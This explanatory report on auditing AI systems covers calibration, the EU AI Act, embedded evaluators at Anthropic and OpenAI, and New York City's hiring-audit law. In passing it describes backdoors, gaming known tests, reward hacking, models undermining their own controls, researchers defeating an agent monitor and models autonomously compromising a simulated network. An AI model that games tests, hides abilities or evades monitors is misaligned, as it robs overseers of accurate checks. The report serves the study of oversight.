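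Models also make mistakes on easy questions. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam tests whether a model gets easy questions right every time. The top score, 92.4 per cent, went to a competitor's model (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). Repetition makes the test demanding, since a model with a 99 per cent chance of answering a question correctly has only a 37 per cent chance of doing so 100 times in a row. A clerk who asks a question once may not see these failures, but an agency that handles the same question thousands of times will.

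### Checking the cited source

If the assistant cites the paragraph of the benefit rules behind its answer, the clerk can read that paragraph and check the answer herself, so she depends less on the assistant's past accuracy. To test a system's citations, an evaluator can take a sample and count how many of the sources exist, how many contain the words quoted and how many support the claim. If 190 of 200 cited paragraphs exist but only 150 support what the assistant wrote, a quarter of its citations don't support its claims, and 40 of those 50 point to real paragraphs. An answer can also be wrong even when the cited paragraph supports it, for example if the assistant quotes last year's rules and they have since changed.

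This safeguard works only if people read the sources. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases involving citations made up by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one case, a court ordered sanctions of more than $110,000 after a filing cited 15 nonexistent cases and included eight invented quotations. The lawyers could have looked the cases up. The tracker doesn't give an error rate, because it leaves out filings in which someone caught the mistake in time. Part of the increase may come from more lawyers using AI or more people looking for errors.

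### What the rules require

In *On AI Governance*, Taipale argues that AI governance should create the conditions in which people have good reason to rely on a system. Several existing rules are meant to do this, but none requires a particular level of calibration.

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Article 14 addresses automation bias and requires a design that lets overseers understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly and override it. For remote biometric identification, Article 14 also generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. A provider could satisfy much of this with a clear manual and a well-placed override button. Neither article requires a system to report its confidence or be able to decline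 to answer, though a supervisory authority could argue that deployers cannot interpret a stated confidence of 90% if the system is right only 75% of the time.

NIST's voluntary framework treats "valid and reliable" as the basis for the other features of trustworthy AI. Its 2024 supplement on generative AI lists "confabulation", meaning false content stated confidently, among the risks, and suggests checking the sources and citations in a system's output. This is the closest match to the measures described here, but it sets no limits.

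China's measures for generative AI require providers to take effective steps to make generated content more accurate and reliable. An earlier draft would have required the content to be true and accurate, which no provider of a language model could have guaranteed. A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee requires a model to refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. These limits concern forbidden content, but they show that a regulator can set numerical standards for when a model declines to answer and guard against models that refuse everything.

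| Provision | What an outsider could measure | What would stay open |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13: interpretable output | Calibration and accuracy by question type | Whether an explanation reflects how the system reached its answer |
| AI Act, Article 14: awareness of over-reliance | How often overseers accept planted errors | How many accepted errors are too many |
| NIST: valid and reliable | Accuracy, with its margin, and consistency over repeated runs | How accurate is accurate enough |
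| NIST: confabulation | False answers, unsupported citations and rates of declining | Falsehoods on questions that nobody can yet answer |
| China: better accuracy | Accuracy before and after the provider's measures | Which measures count as effective |

### Whether overseers catch wrong answers

Even experts are prone to automation bias. In a 2023 experiment on mammograms, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggested classifications that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80 per cent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got about 20 per cent right and the most experienced about 46 per cent. The researchers planted errors far more often than a good system would make them, so the experiment can't show how often overseers miss errors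 in ordinary work, where errors might well be harder to notice because they are rarer.

People may also rely on a system more in cases where it is less accurate. Chiang and Yin (2021) studied people using a model that predicts house prices. Those who didn't know how such models work relied on it more for types of house that were missing from its training data, where it did worse.

If the agency tests its clerks with planted errors, it also needs to count the right answers they overturn, because a clerk who rejects everything will catch every error. Suppose clerks correct half of the assistant's 302 wrong answers but overturn 10 per cent of its 698 right ones. The number of right answers then rises from 698 to 779. If they correct only 20 per cent of the wrong ones, the number falls to 688, and the agency would have done better without the clerks. Article 14 doesn't require the provider to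 measure either rate, so an agency could comply with it without knowing whether its overseers make the answers better or worse.

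## Bringing in an outside assessor

An outside assessor could plant errors in the agency's queue and measure both rates, but the AI Act seldom requires a provider to give one access. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, the provider does this assessment itself.

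### Who assesses high-risk systems

The European Commission's *Article 43* page gives the original division of labour, parts of which the Digital Omnibus has since amended. If a system's use appears in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, the provider assesses it without a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to carry out conformity assessments. Those points include credit scoring, public benefits and emergency triage, so the bank's supplier, the housing benefit agency and the hospital in Lyon can all assess themselves. *Annex VI* gives them three tasks:

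1. Check that the quality management system meets Article 17.
2. Examine the technical documentation and judge from it whether the system meets the Act's requirements.
3. Check that the development process and the monitoring after release match the documentation.

None of these tasks includes running a new test. Examining the documentation should reveal whether the system failed an earlier test, because the file has to contain the test reports. But the person examining it works for the organisation that wants to sell or use the system.

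The provider of a biometric system, such as face recognition, can choose self-assessment only if it has applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's "common specifications" where those exist. Otherwise a notified body must assess the system. In October 2026 only one of the Act's standards was complete, and it covers management procedures. Unless the others are ready when the duties start in December 2027, these providers will need an outside assessor. If the system is for a police, immigration or asylum authority, the market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

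A notified body follows Annex VII. It also starts with the management system and the technical file, but it can demand further tests, must run its own if the provider's tests don't satisfy it, and can obtain access to the trained model as a last resort. It has the same powers over AI in medical devices and other products whose laws already require an outside assessor.

The Commission may extend this procedure to the other listed uses, but it must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity for more work. A shortage of assessors could therefore leave the bank's supplier checking its own product even if self-assessment proves ineffective at preventing harm.

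Companies can also voluntarily hire an outside assessor, for instance to get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The certificate covers only how an organization manages its AI, so a hospital whose triage system misses heart attacks could still earn one.

### What documents reveal

What an assessor can find depends heavily on what the company lets it see. For the triage system, the options are roughly these:

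| Access | What an assessor could find | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Missing tests, contradictions and unsuitable metrics | Whether the figures are true |
| Queries | Error rates on patients the assessor chooses | Rare failures, and the causes of common ones |
| Model internals | Wordings that make the system fail, and abilities it doesn't normally show | How the hospital uses it |
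| The organisation | Abandoned tests, ignored warnings and the habits of the nurses | Whatever staff manage to conceal |

Documents are the easiest to obtain. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions that American state and local governments ask vendors before buying a system. They scored 39 completed forms on a three-point scale and interviewed 19 vendors and officials.

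Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 getting full marks. On training data, 22 got the lowest mark, with answers such as "tens of thousands of images". Of the forms, 21 contained no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned some kind of metric. One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without stating the task, the population or the number of cases. None of the vendors who reported an evaluation had used a public dataset, so a city could not repeat the test.

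The interviews help explain this. The coalition of governments behind the form keeps a public registry of completed copies, and many vendors treated theirs as advertising. One hoped to "maximize the eyeballs" that saw it. Vendors also worried about legal risk and competitors. The coalition mainly checks whether a form is complete, so a vendor can pass without reporting any scores.

The AI Act's technical file is compulsory and goes to authorities instead of the public, so European providers may be more forthcoming, but they would still be describing their own work. Kuehnert and colleagues still find the forms useful for starting a conversation. For example, one vendor wrote that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process". An official can then ask who reviews the cases, how many they see and how often they overrule the system. Agencies that can't interpret the technical answers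 often rely on security or ISO certificates, but no comparable certificate covers bias or how a model behaves.

### What queries reveal

A city that can run its own cases through a system doesn't have to trust the vendor's figure. Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors need at least this "black-box" access, in which they choose the inputs and see the outputs but nothing in between. The evidence comes from the system itself, so the vendor can't easily blame something else for a bad result. The vendor can keep its code and data secret, and the auditor can reuse the same test after the vendor replaces the model. An auditor can also test cases that haven't happened yet, such as a winter with twice as many flu patients.

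Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which a starting assumption stands until the evidence is strong enough to reject it. They compare that assumption to a legal presumption, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. The choice of presumption can determine the audit's result. Suppose an auditor tests the triage system on 500 new patients, the required accuracy is 90 per cent, and a finding needs 95 per cent confidence.

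- **The system gets 460 right (92 per cent).** If the hospital has to prove that the system exceeds 90 per cent, it narrowly fails by the exact calculation given earlier.
- **The system gets 440 right (88 per cent).** If the auditor has to prove that the system falls short, the hospital passes, because a system with a true accuracy of 90 per cent would do this badly about one time in 12.

The worse result can therefore pass under the more lenient rule while the better result fails under the stricter one. A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets the more lenient rule because of the presumption of conformity.

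Cen and Alur acknowledge that queries can't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and may not provide what a court needs to compensate a victim.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) adds that queries can mislead an auditor about the system itself. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and may miss failures that ordinary test sets don't provoke, including backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. If a filter removes bad answers before the auditor sees them, the auditor can't tell how the model would behave without it. A developer who knows the test can also correct the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying fault.

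### What model internals reveal

An auditor with "white-box" access can read a model's weights, follow its internal calculations and train it further. This makes the search for failures much more efficient because the auditor can calculate gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a small change in the input. For the triage system, the auditor can work out which change of wording in an intake note would lower the urgency score most, rather than guess which notes might confuse the system. The auditor then makes that change and repeats the process until the system ranks a heart attack as minor.

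Further training can reveal abilities that a model doesn't normally show. Suppose a model refuses to help with cyberattacks but helps competently after a little extra training. It probably had most of the ability already, and anyone who stole the weights could bring it out the same way.

Developers have good reason to fear such theft. As a compromise, Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box access", in which the auditor can run any process on the model but can't copy its weights. They also recommend "outside-the-box" access to material such as training data, source code and the developer's own test results. This material may be the better place to investigate why the triage system underrates heart attacks in older women, because the old intake notes would show whether nurses made the same mistake.

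Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models and would benefit from wider access. Cen and Alur doubt that auditors will often need to see the entire training process, because audits of many different systems can't be tailored to the details of each. How much access an auditor needs seems to depend on the claim being tested. To check whether a system sorts 90 per cent of patients correctly, an auditor only needs to query it on a good random sample of them. But a claim that a model will never help someone attack a hospital's network is false if even one input in a million gets it to help, so the auditor needs the most powerful search available.

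### What the organisation reveals

A model's danger also depends on who can use it, how well the company protects it and whether managers act on bad news. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues therefore argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) that auditors should examine whole companies, including models that staff use internally before release. They also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

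| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess particular systems, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best current practice |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess company-wide risks | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still fewer of the company's claims for granted | Not yet feasible |
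| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Until AAL-4 becomes feasible, any audit of these developers has to assume some honesty from the company. Stating this assumption on the label would help readers who might otherwise take "independently audited" as a guarantee.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to state the assumptions they depend on and to expire when those no longer hold. An auditor might look at a company's governance once a year, review each major release and use software to watch for changes in between.

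### METR inside Anthropic

Developers have begun to let evaluators work on their premises. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model come too late, because some serious risks arise while a company is still developing the model or using it internally. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, happened well before any release.

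The most detailed public example is METR's work at Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed what the company's February risk report said about AI speeding up AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about how people used its model. METR considered the survey weak evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were framed.

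*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR staff then worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with effort equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on test scores, computation, headcount and the use of AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that they did not try the unreleased models. They therefore examined the company's records of those models rather than the models' behaviour.

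METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion draws on several estimates:

| Basis | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of a combined benchmark score | 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Alternative analyses of the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
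| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, which also uses unpublished evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be a surprise |

The interval for the main analysis covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The alternative analyses better reflect the total uncertainty, since METR thought most of them fit the data about equally well. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the change. Its subjective guess is that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

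Access to private data affected these results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump followed by progress at the old pace. With unreleased models included, the data no longer fit that reading, and the estimate rises to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document.

It also let METR compare two versions of the same report. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought it more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above 2 plausible. The public wording was not false, but readers could not tell how much doubt it left out without seeing the private version. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been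 more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold at the time.

#### The redactions

Readers cannot check METR's own work in the same way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but told readers they would have to rely on its judgement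 more than would be ideal.

Anthropic said it made the redactions because the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. The reason is plausible, and a safety evaluator is unlikely to want to speed up the race. But Anthropic both decides what is too dangerous to publish and benefits commercially from keeping it secret, so an outsider can't tell whether a particular redaction was made for safety or for commercial advantage.

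In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and likened them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. The comparison with banks is only partly apt, because a bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change course, while METR can publish criticism but Anthropic is free to ignore it. In Bovens's terms, METR can question and judge, but somebody else has to impose the consequences.

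### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, whether training encourages this, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal such attempts. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, to see how well they capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without properly doing the task). Transluce will therefore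 judge whether the tests are valid, which a company is poorly placed to do for its own tests.

Apollo Research also obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Without that right, an assessor might report that it found no problem, and readers would not know which models or records it had been unable to see.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the September promise but credits OpenAI for choosing credible partners without being forced to.

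Even a short visit can turn up faults. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR reports that they found several new vulnerabilities. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. A follow-up visit could confirm whether it has, if OpenAI agreed to one.

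### The UK's cyber tests

An outsider can also measure a capability directly, without interpreting anyone's records. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, did this in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026). It asked two OpenAI models to take over its hardest simulated company network, which had hardened defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both models succeeded without human help in every completed run and did original security research along the way. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, and no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

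The test conditions limit what can be concluded from this. The models ran with their safeguards off, so the tests measured their capabilities rather than what a customer could persuade them to do. Nobody was defending the network, and a real security team might have noticed the intrusion. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the institute intended, and they might have struggled without that extra access. The number of runs matters too, because even ten successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74 per cent.

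The institute believes the results support OpenAI's own rating of both models as "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate, because that rating obliges it to apply expensive safeguards. The same kind of test would be more valuable for checking a claim that a model is below a threshold, because the developer then has a reason to be optimistic.

### Proving which model produced a score

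A developer could let an assessor test one model and then sell a cheaper one. Cryptography and secure hardware can expose this switch without revealing the model.

With cryptography, the developer first publishes a commitment to the model, which is a short code calculated from the weights that would no longer match if anyone altered them. After the test, the developer produces a zero-knowledge proof that the weights behind the code turn the given inputs into the given outputs. The proof discloses nothing else about the weights. The assessor can check it quickly, but producing it takes far more computation than running the model, so this method is expensive for large models.

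Secure hardware is a cheaper way to confirm which model produced an output. A chip runs the model in a protected area and signs a statement recording the program and weights it loaded and the output. It signs with a secret key stored inside, so the assessor has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's defences. Those defences can fail, and in 2018 researchers showed that the Foreshadow attack could extract such keys from Intel processors.

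With either method, the hospital could prove that version 3.1 of its triage system produced the 2,000 suggestions in its report. If the system issued a proof with every later suggestion, the hospital could also show that nurses were using the version it had tested. But the proof for the report would be just as valid if the sample left out patients who speak little French, or if the senior doctors who supplied the right answers were wrong about heart attacks in women. It would also cover only the run that the hospital chose to report. An assessor would need to set the test or control the log to rule out the possibility that the hospital had discarded nine other runs.

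### Independence, expertise and secrecy

Cen and Alur distinguish external auditors, whom the audited organisation hires, from third-party auditors such as regulators and journalists. A hired auditor who reaches an unwelcome conclusion may lose the client, who may then look for someone more lenient. If each of five auditors had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly passing a bad system, a company that tried all five would have a 41 per cent chance of getting at least one pass.

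The AI Act partly guards against this. A provider can choose any notified body, but must declare that it hasn't submitted the same application to another, and notified bodies have to tell each other about refusals. The voluntary assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI have no such legal protection. Brundage and colleagues propose compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping around, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They also want new ways of paying auditors, so that auditors depend less on the companies they audit. Cen and Alur note that the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms, bars an auditor from auditing the same platform for more than ten consecutive years.

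METR's experience suggests that refusing a fee is not enough to make an assessor independent. METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it used free tokens (credit for running the company's models), and it announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. But it still needs the company's permission for access, and it acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect that access in future. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion. An auditor with a legal right to the data could have finished the check.

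Outside assessors can have conflicts of interest because AI companies want to hire the people who understand these models best. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. The pool of evaluators is also small. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and gives technical help to the European AI Office. A weakness in its methods could therefore affect checks of most leading developers.

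To increase the number of auditors without lowering their quality, Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation scheme for auditors and a body to audit them. The model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the accountants of listed companies in the United States. Several of the paper's authors work for evaluators that would gain business from more auditing, but a body with the power to revoke accreditation would constrain those evaluators too. Such a body would be especially useful where audits are compulsory, as they are for hiring software in New York City, because a law can create demand for auditors much faster than anyone can train them.

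Secrecy is harder to deal with because some of it protects the public, and evaluators can be hacked. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole a key to publicly available models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping sensitive material on their own premises or showing it to only a few members of the audit team.

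Neither precaution helps readers of a redacted report. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary for them and giving the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. In Anthropic's case, a regulator could then compare METR's conclusions with the evidence behind them. Mowshowitz, who accepts the redactions as necessary to get any report, suggests that Congress ask for the full version and subpoena the company to get it.

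## New York City's hiring audits as a test case

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to let assessors in, but New York City's Local Law 144 has, since July 2023, required outside audits of AI software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes the city as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Researchers and a state auditor have since examined both the audits and the agency that enforces the law.

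An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor check it every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Candidates may ask for a different process, but the employer need not offer one unless another law requires it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, with penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

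### What the auditor calculates

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool moves forward. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women move forward, the women's impact ratio is 0.42 ÷ 0.50, or 0.84. The auditor calculates these figures for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, such as Hispanic women.

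Readers usually compare the result with the four-fifths rule, from US federal guidelines of 1978, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method may put a group at a disadvantage. The women in the example pass this test, but would fail it if only 39 of them had advanced. The test is a rule of thumb rather than a legal definition of discrimination, and Local Law 144 doesn't set this or any other minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied with the audit law, though it may have broken a separate law against discrimination.

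With so few applicants, a ratio of 0.84 is also weak evidence of how the tool treats women. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.62 to 1.14, so the tool might heavily disadvantage women or slightly favour them.

For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor reports a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, object that employers set their own cut-offs, which may be far from the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median. The published ratio of the two rates is 1, which indicates parity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 15 of them are men, women advance at a third of the men's rate.

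None of these figures measures whether the tool picks good workers. Given enough applicants, software that tossed a coin for each one would produce ratios close to 1 for every group but be useless for hiring. To find out whether the tool works, the employer would have to track how well its hires do their jobs, just as the bank would have to track whether its loans are repaid.

### Looking for the audits

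In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched employers' websites as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Wright and colleagues chose mostly employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs.

| | Employers | Posted an audit report | Posted a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
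| Without such openings | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion, so it doesn't follow that 95 per cent of these employers were breaking it. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in another way. Two employers can therefore run identical software and have different duties, because one ranks the score first among its criteria and the other ranks it second. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* had warned that the draft rule defined covered tools too narrowly.

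An outsider can't see how an employer weighs its hiring criteria. A missing report may mean that the employer uses no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, has never heard of the law, or has hidden a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", where researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law. The researchers wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One said it used the kind of tool the law covers, but not for jobs in New York.

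Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. (The paper also gives the share above the threshold as 96 per cent, but 377 of 386 is about 98 per cent.) But auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of the rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the search began, and the researchers could not establish why.

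Employers have a motive to publish only flattering audits, though the evidence doesn't prove that they do. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for non-compliance at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more. An employer with a poor ratio may find it safer to break the audit law than to publish a result that could be used against it in a lawsuit.

### What the published audits contain

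Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, since one report can cover several tools or jobs. The collection included audits for about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An industry report had found that over 98 per cent of these companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software may not be covered by the law, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show how many companies are evading it.

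In this larger collection, 53 per cent of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This contradicts the earlier study less than it appears to, because the figure counts audits rather than ratios. An audit with a full breakdown has 23 ratios, and some of those for small groups will be low by chance.

The data behind the ratios were often a bigger problem than the ratios themselves. The law allows auditors to use test data when there is too little historical data, from real uses of the tool, for a statistically significant audit. About 16 per cent of the reports used test data, and the researchers could not tell which kind another 9 per cent used. In one case the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so the resulting ratios gave no information about the hiring tool.

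Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, seem to share some underlying results. Pooling could be an innocent explanation, and it makes samples bigger. But readers often can't tell how many of the applicants applied to the employer that posted the audit, or what cut-off that employer uses. Cen and Alur note that the rules also don't stop an auditor from leaving out some historical data, such as a particular period, as long as the audit discloses the omission.

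Publishing the counts let outsiders catch mistakes. In some tables the selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number who applied. In 54 per cent of audits at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest selection rate, as the law requires. Most of these came from one auditor's method of combining results, and the remaining case came from leaving small groups out of the comparison. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who sell audit software, also list the impact ratio and data reliability among the law's practical difficulties.

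Some auditors still drew confident conclusions. One declared that tools had "passed" even when it didn't know the sex or race of the vast majority of applicants.

### What missing data can hide

Applicants often decline to give their sex or race. Auditors leave these people out of the ratios and report only how many there were. Some data were missing in 83 per cent of the audits, and in several, applicants whose sex or race was unknown far outnumbered the rest.

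Suppose another 50 people applied besides the 100 men and 100 women, without stating their sex, and 10 of them advanced. The true ratio depends on the sex of the 10 who advanced and the 40 who did not.

| The 50 unknown applicants | Women's rate | Men's rate | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in a published audit | 42 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.84 |
| All women | 52 of 150 | 50 of 100 | 0.69 |
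| All men | 42 of 100 | 60 of 150 | 1.05 |
| 25 of each, with 5 of each advancing | 47 of 125 | 55 of 125 | 0.85 |
| The 10 who advanced were men, the other 40 women | 42 of 140 | 60 of 110 | 0.55 |

The same audit is therefore compatible with a tool that clearly fails the four-fifths rule and with one that slightly favours women. The reader of a real audit is worse off than this, because the law doesn't require it to state that 10 of the 50 advanced. Gerchick and colleagues handle this by assuming that all the unknown applicants belong to one group, and that either none or all of them advanced:

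lowest rate = selected ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)

highest rate = (selected + unknown applicants) ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)

The women's rate in the example is between 28 per cent (42 ÷ 150) and 61 per cent (92 ÷ 150). With the men's rate held at 50 per cent, the impact ratio could range from 0.56 to 1.23.

When the researchers did this for the published audits, 70 per cent of the impact ratios had a lower bound below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If the missing applicants instead have the same mix of sex and race as the known ones, the share falls to 28 per cent. Both figures show how many apparently acceptable results depend on applicants the audit has almost no information about. Neither is an estimate of how many tools are biased.

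Reporting how many applicants of unknown sex advanced would take very little effort. In the example, only 20 per cent of them did, compared with 46 per cent of everyone else. This gap would give a regulator a reason to ask why people who left the question blank did so badly, though it wouldn't reveal their sex.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called it "ineffective". The city department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144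 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts such audits itself, including HireVue audits mentioned above.)

The 32 companies came from lists compiled at Cornell and by the American Civil Liberties Union, so all of them had published something. The comparison shows that the department overlooked problems in reports it had, but not how many employers should have published a report and didn't.

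The department relied mainly on complaints to find those employers, but when the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline to report problems with hiring tools, 75 per cent of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. To complain, a job seeker would also have to know that a tool had scored her and that the law covered it. The students in the Cornell study usually could not establish this, even with training and half an hour per employer.

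In its response, the department said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had focused on complaints because its resources were limited. The first claim is weak, because such evidence was unlikely to turn up while the department waited for complaints that the helpline was sending elsewhere. The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to route complaints properly, track the yearly audits, consult the city's technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It would not commit to researching why it received so few complaints, looking for unreported violations, or fully investigating the ones the Comptroller had found.

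The city has since taken a harder line on business in general. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with more money and staff, a new research division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Algorithmic decision-making is among the department's priorities, and the law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. These changes suggest greater capacity, but none of them involves a penalty under the hiring law.

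A 2026 local law also orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. In May, a council member proposed an AI oversight office inside the department, and supporters linked the proposal to gaps in enforcing the hiring law, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026), a partly AI-written local news report. The Council's speaker, Julie Menin, made the most ambitious proposal in September. She wants to require AI systems sold in the city to pass outside validation and to let residents sue AI companies when jailbroken tools harm them, Gioino reports in *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (2026).

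### Faults in the law and faults in its enforcement

Better enforcement would have fixed only some of these problems.

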